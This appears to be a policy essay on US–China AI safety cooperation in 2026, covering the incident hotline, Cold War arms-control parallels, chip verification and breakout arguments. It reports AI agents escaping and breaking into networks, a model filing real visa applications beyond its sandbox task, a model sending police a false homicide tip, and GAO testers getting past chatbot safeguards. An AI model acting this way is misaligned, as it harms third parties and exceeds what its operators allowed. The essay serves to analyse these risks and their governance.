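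Trump, who dislikes the word "artificial", uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and so do his officials. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the name, and the White House said in a statement that the leaders had agreed to use it. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". Chinese officials still say AI.

The difference in names would matter if one government later argued that the agreement covered only superintelligence, not ordinary AI systems, though there is no sign that either intends to. The greater weakness is that the two texts contain so little. The 1963 hotline memorandum was a single signed document with a technical annex, whereas in 2026 each government published its own text, with only one sentence about the channel.

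### Bessent in New York, Trump in Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. He confirmed that they had agreed to a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also said nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

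Two days later a China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), welcomed the dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened those restrictions with a rule that limits Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power on advanced American chips in other countries. Bessent's own department wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to a Bloomberg report published in Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Chinese foreign and commerce ministries both objected, but Xi still met Trump three days later at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen.

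The meeting also went ahead even though Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over an affair with a woman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, and Bessent said the subject did not come up. Spying allegations had ended the laboratory exchanges in 1999, but this time the president wanted the talks.

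On 20 November, back in the United States, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human control of military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains this understanding. In the Chinese account, given in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but does not mention military use. This account neither contradicts nor confirms Bessent's statement.

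Bessent also described the understanding in more than one way. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a commander ordered an attack by a hundred drones and each drone then picked its own target, the attack would violate the first version but not the second.

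The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but it is a much weaker commitment. Both governments put the same point in writing in 2024, whereas in 2026 one official reported a conversation, which he described as one of the main achievements of his president's trip. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organization, told VOA that he agreed with the principle, but that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He noted that the Chinese military wants AI partly to decide faster than its enemies.

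### Has the channel opened?

It is unclear whether the channel works. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent did not say in his November speech whether it was operating. A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

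It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. UDN reported about a week beforehand that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described it as planned for that month.

The two governments left the details for this meeting because they ran out of time in September, according to Chinese negotiators quoted in Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. By its account, the two sides still had to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They also had to decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report. This list probably reflects official thinking, because Yuyuan Tantian is a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster.

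Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing escapes and breaks into the computers of a Chinese port. The company would first have to notice and tell its own government. American officials would then have to judge whether the break-in was serious enough to report, find the right person in Beijing, and say enough about the agent for the Chinese to stop it. Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe them, because a government that had attacked the port deliberately would also call it an accident. The 1972 naval agreement set procedures for most of these steps, and even specified which attaché received the complaint.

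Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent's unauthorized entry into networks in either country is one of the most likely reasons for an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says that anything touching the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders. These proposals, reported in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, are compatible but would require different staff, since a problem with a hospital's computers might need engineers and one with a nuclear warning system would need soldiers.

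Godek and Elmgren have the most detailed plan for organizing this work. They want a standing dialogue in which the two sides would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for reporting incidents and review each one afterwards. The reviews would resemble those held under the US–Soviet naval agreement. Technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists would meet in separate groups, and existing military channels would handle AI that causes physical harm, such as an armed drone. Without agencies that can evaluate models and authorize action, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process", according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

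### What neither side has promised

Neither government has promised to slow AI development, limit the size or abilities of models, or let the other inspect its laboratories. They expect to exchange methods for testing models before release, but neither has promised the other that its companies will use them. The United States has not offered to relax its chip restrictions in return for Chinese cooperation.

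At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. The same day, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Mint reports that Trump also said both he and Xi wanted regulations, so Trump's position may depend on who would write them.

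Experts did not expect more. Chan told the French news agency AFP that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

### Did countries in a race open a channel?

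Supporters of cooperation can now argue that race talk does not prevent cooperation, because two governments that describe AI as a race have opened a line to warn each other about AI. The argument is partly right, but it overstates two things.

The first is how far both governments describe AI as a race. The American government certainly does. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports Bessent's September remarks to a House committee, in which he said that Chinese developers steal from American models. "It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this," he said, and added that it mattered to him as the person who manages the relationship with China on AI. Bessent therefore frames China as the rival while running the talks meant to reduce the danger. Chinese officials mostly avoid the word "race". The China Daily editorial called for cooperation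 first, competition within limits and differences kept under control. China is still competing hard, and because it is behind, it also benefits from official language that plays down the contest.

The word "opened" is also premature, because the governments have only agreed to establish a channel. Even so, the agreement is evidence against the strong version of the critics' claim, that a security framing rules out cooperation. The United States agreed to the channel while treating AI as a contest it had to win, and tightened its chip restrictions in the same weeks.

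The agreement provides little evidence about the middle version, because neither side has had to give up an advantage so far. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve the talks, which suggests that an agreement may be harder to reach if China catches up.

The dates suggest that fear of a particular danger contributed to the incident channel. In May the two leaders agreed only to talk. Over the summer the public learned that hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and that another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government health portal. In September the two governments agreed on the channel. Teng, an expert quoted by China Daily, called such cooperation "responsible self-protection" and compared it to US–Soviet work on nuclear risk.

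Trade is another possible explanation for the AI agreement. The agreement was one item in an eight-point package that also included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the officials who negotiated it were also negotiating the trade truce. Both presidents wanted a successful visit, and a sentence about AI was easy to add. If trade was the main reason, strain on the truce could also weaken the channel. A dispute over Taiwan would also be a harder test of the channel than anything since September, because Beijing suspended unrelated climate and drug talks over the island in August 2022.

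## Do the conditions hold for artificial intelligence?

In the Cold War, security officials cooperated when the people who made the final decisions expected to lose little, and when cheating would either be detected or bring little advantage. Whether AI meets these conditions depends on the kind of cooperation. A warning about an escaped program, a joint test of a model, and a ceiling on how powerful a model any country may train require very different sacrifices. So far the United States and China have agreed only to set up a communication line for warnings about escaped programs.

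### Escaped agents

In the summer of 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), the models had acted on their own, reached the open internet and carried out intrusions that affected the platform.

In October Anthropic, another American developer, disclosed a smaller failure. It had told a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

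A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its networks cannot easily tell an accident from an attack. Schelling's point that decisions, not accidents, cause wars applies here too, since the worst harm might come from how that government responds.

Washington now treats these failures as a threat to the United States. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House group Trump set up to coordinate federal AI policy, responded to Anthropic's disclosure by calling incident reporting "a critical national security obligation" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force. Trump is less worried. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA.

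Beijing's treatment of its own companies is the best evidence that it is worried. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that China's internet regulator recently required safety tests and safeguards against loss of control. The government has also sent officials into Chinese laboratories to discuss holding back the most advanced models. Because these steps could cost Chinese companies money, they are stronger evidence of official fears than Xi's remarks at summits.

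But the best-known incidents involved American AI agents, and most of the victims were American. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Americans should run their tests more carefully. The damage has also been slight compared with what both governments feared in October 1962. And each side can blame the other for AI attacks, as Soviet and American sailors blamed each other for collisions. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the software company Emergent's news page, reports that Bessent attributed a cyberattack on a French blood bank to Chinese AI models, though this is not a strong source.

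The two governments may find it easier to see misuse by terrorists as a common danger, since neither gains if a third party uses a chatbot to attack a power grid. In spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to get four popular American chatbots to help them plan attacks. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four at first refused or removed information, but that the investigators got usable material from each within 12 hours.

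### What safety research gives away

The size of the expected loss best distinguished the Cold War successes from the failures. For AI, the size of that loss depends on how much the knowledge that makes a model safer also makes it more capable.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists four ways joint safety research could harm a participant. The research could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the participant, expose secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage, such as a hidden back door in software that both sides build. Tests of whether a model can help design biological or nuclear weapons carry a high risk of exposing secrets, because the testers have to know what a correct answer looks like.

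Safety and capability overlap considerably. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the answers they liked. This makes models less likely to give harmful replies, but it also makes them more useful, and RAND notes that it could teach a model Communist Party ideology just as well. Developers can also use a test of a model's hacking skill to train that skill. Research on how models work internally is mainly meant to make them trustworthy, but in a few cases it has inspired more efficient designs. Chinese developers would value such designs most because they are short of advanced chips.

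Bucknall and colleagues find that research on verification and on shared protocols may be best suited to cooperation between rivals. They compared the risks of four areas but not the benefits, so the finding concerns only where cooperation is least risky. Verification is also a plausible candidate because a monitoring tool that only one side understands will not reassure the other.

RAND also objects that "seatbelts and brakes" for Chinese AI could help Chinese organizations drive faster. Chinese officers have used almost the same comparison against American proposals for safety rules at sea. According to RAND, American officials worried that locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness. A more reliable Chinese model might similarly be used in weapons that are still not reliable enough.

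Chinese researchers are skilled and would probably discover most safety techniques anyway. RAND accepts this but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. This argument overlooks the fact that Chinese models would run without the safeguard during those months, and an escaped agent could reach American networks.

### Sorting four things by complexity

Ding's study of nuclear locks suggests asking how much of a technology passes only through repeated contact between specialists. Applied to four things that the United States and China might share, the question gives these answers:

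| What one side shares | Complexity | What the other could gain | Contact needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alert | Low | Hints about what the agent can do and how its developer's security failed | Duty officers who test the line and know each other's procedures |
| Testing standard | Low | Little beyond safer products | Occasional meetings to agree on terms |
| Evaluation method | High | Tasks that could also train the ability they measure | Repeated joint work between people who test models |
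| Access to a model's weights | Low for a copy, high for guarded access | The whole model, if it gets a copy | Teams working at each other's sites, for guarded access |

An alert has to include where the agent is operating, what it is doing and how to cut it off, but the recipient does not need to understand how the model works. The alert does reveal some information, but Hoefer notes that a full account of an incident may show exactly what failed and what engineers knew at the time. Governments will therefore probably share the first warning more readily than the later investigation.

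A testing standard can simply be published. In October three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, issued voluntary practices for handling incidents when training and testing AI agents. They advise developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting. Any Chinese engineer can read them, just as Soviet diplomats could read the 1962 speech on locks. Ideas can also travel from China to the United States. Lee and Hedlin describe a framework by the Chinese developer Z.ai and the organization Concordia, which sorts models into those safe to publish in full, those that need a staged or restricted release, and those that developers should hold back for review.

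Evaluation methods are harder to share because the result depends on the tester's skill. To find out whether a model can break into computers, a tester tries different instructions and tools until the model performs as well as it can. An unskilled tester may wrongly conclude that the model is harmless. The Government Accountability Office said that the time needed to get past a chatbot's safeguards could vary with the user's experience, and it withheld its own prompts and methods from the public. The "negative guidance" that American scientists used with France and Russia might work here. Chinese testers would describe their own method, and American testers would say only where that method was likely to mislead.

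Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and alter it. Ding's test is misleading on its own here, because copying a file takes no know-how. Handing over weights is like handing over the bomb along with its lock, and the size of that loss rules it out regardless of complexity. A developer could instead let foreign specialists run tests on its own computers, much as American and Soviet scientists measured each other's explosions in 1988. That would require the same kind of preparation, and people who had worked together before. Some Chinese developers already publish their weights, so American specialists can study those models without asking anyone. Publication also makes incident reporting harder, because a developer knows much less about how other people are using the model.

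### A permissive action link for AI

Several researchers have proposed mechanisms that would do for AI roughly what coded locks did for nuclear weapons. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include kill switches for AI chips, and three include offline licensing, under which a chip's built-in software lets it work only while it holds a valid licence.

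American commanders held the codes to the PALs on American bombs, but under an international agreement on chip licensing, an outside authority might be able to withhold a licence or shut down a country's chips. China still buys some advanced American chips under export licences from Washington, and its officials would probably suspect a hidden off switch, as Pakistani officials did when they considered American locks. China would therefore need far more trust to accept the proposals than the Soviets needed in 1962, when they could take the idea of PALs and build their own.

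The two also guard against different failures. A PAL stops someone without authority from using a weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic were entitled to run their agents, and the trouble came from what the agents then did, so a licence to use the chips would not have prevented the visa applications.

A closer equivalent would be a dependable way for a developer or its government to stop a model that has gone wrong. California's governor published proposals in November that would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Each country could adopt such a rule separately and explain it publicly, without giving the other the power to shut down its models. But someone would have to notice the problem first.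 Bucknall and colleagues say a state could also share a technique that reliably keeps an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval, if the technique lowered the risk for everyone and revealed nothing sensitive. They do not claim that a reliable one exists.

RAND's 2025 advice is to build relationships with Chinese specialists early, and perhaps to focus on subjects such as risk management and incident reporting rather than technical cooperation. This fits the Cold War record, in which rivals agreed most readily on measures that required them to give up little. RAND also notes that Americans might learn something, because all three of China's AI regulations in early 2025 required some form of incident reporting.

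RAND's history is less convincing. RAND says earlier engagement made it possible to share locks with the Soviet Union, but American and Soviet weapons scientists had had very little contact by 1962, and the idea was simple enough to share without it. Contact mattered for the complex work with Russia in the 1990s. This is a problem for the advice too, because officials who discuss only reporting forms and risk frameworks may get to know each other without learning to work together on evaluations, where they would need the practice.

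### Counting chips

Most proposals for verifying a limit on AI start with computing power, because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialized chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into three parts: monitoring the chips that countries declare, tracking new ones as they leave the factory, and finding hidden ones.

They consider the first two technically achievable. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use could show what a declared data centre is doing, and if doubt remained, the operator could cut the power. New chips come from a narrow supply chain, with fewer factories to watch than nuclear inspectors ever had. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

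Finding hidden chips is much harder. Researchers at Epoch AI traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, they attributed 1.1 million only to China in general, and about 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 chips of a type common in 2024, but they may miss smaller ones. If the untraced Chinese chips were all of that type, they could fill more than a hundred data centres near that threshold. As developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, a cheat needs fewer chips and can hide them in more places.

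Koopmanschap and Barten assessed only technical feasibility and left out consumer chips and the legal and political objections. The political objections are serious, since seven of the eight proposals rely on on-site inspectors. Foreign inspectors checking a company's compliance might also learn its methods, and Coe and Vaynman found this problem behind many failed arms control proposals. Half of the eight proposals try to avoid it with cryptographic proofs that would confirm which training run a developer carried out without revealing its contents. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory gate under the 1987 INF Treaty worked on the same principle. Engineers would have to show that such proofs work on real training runs before either government could rely on them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that published research on verification could also help people evade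 it.

An incident channel needs almost none of this. Neither government would gain much by withholding warnings, except that it could hide an embarrassment, and the victim might discover the break-in anyway.

### Laboratories, companies and institutes

During the Cold War, governments owned or funded the laboratories where nuclear weapons specialists worked, so a minister could order Russian and American specialists to meet. Private companies hold most of the comparable knowledge about AI. They compete with each other as well as with foreign rivals, and their engineers do not work for the officials who would answer an incident hotline.

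The American government has limited expertise of its own. Its main testing body, a Commerce Department centre called CAISSI, has an annual budget of about $15 million, according to Lee and Hedlin. Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million, although British developers released only one notable model in 2025, compared with 59 from American developers. China has no equivalent body. Several ministries and agencies share responsibility for AI, but many of the people with the most technical experience work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models, so officials with the authority to question a laboratory may lack the knowledge to judge its answers.

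Academic contact between Americans and Chinese is much closer than it was between Americans and Soviets in 1963. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and that since 2017 China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. Still, most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors, and university researchers seldom know what went wrong inside a company's test environment. Contact has also strengthened Chinese capabilities. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced a neural network design that greatly advanced the field.

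This weak link between governments' specialists need not prevent a simple agreement, since Washington and Moscow set up the hotline without a link between theirs. It would matter more for keeping a complex agreement working, which is what the yearly meetings of US and Soviet naval officers did.

### Who has to report, and to whom

A government can pass on a warning only if it has received one. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress, Lee and Hedlin write. In September the leading companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord does not require them to notify regulators and sets no deadlines.

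The Super Intelligence Force said in October that reporting was "not optional", but Curi and colleagues note that it did not say how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be. It assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to design a reporting process. In November it softened its position, urging federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily disclosed serious incidents, according to Emergent. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies have promised to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and that an independent committee to oversee the teams is due to meet by 31 January 2027.

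Some states have gone further. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. A report to a state agency may take time to reach the federal officials who would call Beijing.

The offer of limited liability resembles the 1963 bargain in which the Joint Chiefs accepted the test ban in exchange for safeguards. Companies have good reason to want such a bargain, because a candid report that helps prevent the next incident could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what the company knew. But Congress might refuse to limit liability. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, has called for legislation on AI safety threats.

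The Philadelphia case shows that present arrangements are far too slow for an incident channel. The model sent its false tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. If the same delay followed an intrusion into a Chinese power company, the Chinese would probably find the intruder and draw their own conclusions before anyone in Washington knew about the intrusion.

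The two governments would also need a broader definition of an incident for the channel than the October guidance provides. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's safeguards. It does not count an outsider's attack that tricks the agent into misbehaving. This distinction helps engineers find the cause of a failure, but it would make little difference to a Chinese hospital whose computers an American agent had shut down.

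American officials have also split the tasks. Bessent's Treasury negotiates with the Chinese while Clayton's force collects reports from companies, so somebody has to connect the two efforts.

### Does racing lower standards at home?

Security framing may also weaken safety rules inside a country, which would leave its government with less to offer a rival. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that developers and some safety organizations use talk of an arms race with China to justify adopting AI in defence and critical infrastructure without the proof of safety that engineers demand from other dangerous systems. As a result, the paper argues, American forces may come to depend on unreliable systems that adversaries can exploit.

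Khlaaf and Myers West compare AI with nuclear engineering. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped found the analysis of technological risk during the Cold War. He suggested that nuclear power should add at most a risk comparable to those people normally accept in daily life, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. He also held that experts should estimate risks and democratic institutions should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI developers both estimate the risks and decide which to accept.

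Starr worked out his thresholds in the middle of an arms race, which complicates their argument. Rivalry with the Soviet Union did not prevent Americans from setting strict limits for nuclear power. This suggests that the outcome depends on who sets the standards and whether they can enforce them. The events of autumn 2026 are also ambiguous. Officials invoked national security when they demanded reports from AI companies, but a month later the same task force recommended easing the companies' liability.

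### Breakout

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* contains the best-known argument that a serious agreement on AI cannot last. He reasons that governments that believe AI is powerful enough to be dangerous will also believe that the first to reach superintelligence could gain a decisive military advantage. In a tight race, a lead of a few months might be enough. Either side could then break out of an agreement by secretly resuming work, and each would fear that the other was about to do so.

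He contrasts this with the nuclear treaties of the 1980s, which left each side with thousands of warheads. A side that cheated by building a few hundred more would have gained little, because the other could still strike back. An agreement to stop short of superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, under which the first country to cheat might win everything.

Under Coe and Vaynman's formula, whether a deal can hold without inspections depends heavily on how easy breakout is. In the earlier example, with a weapon worth 5 and a 10 per cent chance that a secret attempt would succeed, a 32 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt was enough. If the chance of success rises to 30 per cent, the cheating state expects to gain 0.9 × 0.3 × 5 − 0.1, or 1.25. The most it can lose is 0.9, so even certain detection would not be enough.

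AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) replies that the race also endangers the winner. A country close to superintelligence might provoke an attack on its data centres, lose control of the system, or hand overwhelming power to the few people who ran it. If both governments understand this, each prefers mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to, as in Rousseau's stag hunt. The formula supports this reply, since if avoiding the race is worth 2 instead of 1, a 56 per cent chance of detection is enough even when breakout is easy.

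The numbers are invented, and the reply depends on what leaders believe about the danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said more about it than most people who run AI companies. On 30 November he called for laws to slow the most advanced development, including a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". AI Frontiers also assumes that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI work, which looks doubtful when companies train commercial models in their own enormous data centres.

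Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, question whether breakout would bring a lasting victory. They argue that American chip restrictions have slowed China but will only delay its getting very powerful AI, so the United States should compete and negotiate at the same time. They want Washington to reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule, because Chinese leaders who believed otherwise might cut corners on safety or even go to war. On Aschenbrenner's view, one of the conditions behind the Cold War agreements is missing, because a government that expects to win the rivalry outright has less reason to make it safer. That condition holds if Brundage and Werner are right about how quickly China will catch up.

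American hawks reach the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants agreements because it is behind and would gain by slowing the leader. American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, they say, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies evaded it. They add that inspectors could not see a violation, because the same model can draft both a legal document and a fraudulent email. They recommend that the United States and its allies instead deny China chips, chip-making tools, software and skilled people.

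The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that Dodge and Hochberg's fear of cheating is reasonable, but their alternative, a chip embargo, has some of the same weaknesses as a treaty. As evidence that chip controls leak, they cite fraud charges in Singapore over servers containing restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought access to such chips through cloud services. (They acknowledge that an AI model largely wrote the section with these examples, though they edited it.) If governments cannot track chips well enough to verify a treaty, they will also have trouble enforcing an embargo, although an embargo doesn't require anyone to know what the chips are computing. The argument about cheating is also a weak objection to an incident alert, which limits nobody's research.

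Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to secure a clear lead before seeking an agreement with China. It would then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. The nearest precedent is the Baruch Plan, which Stalin refused when the United States proposed it, also from a clear lead.
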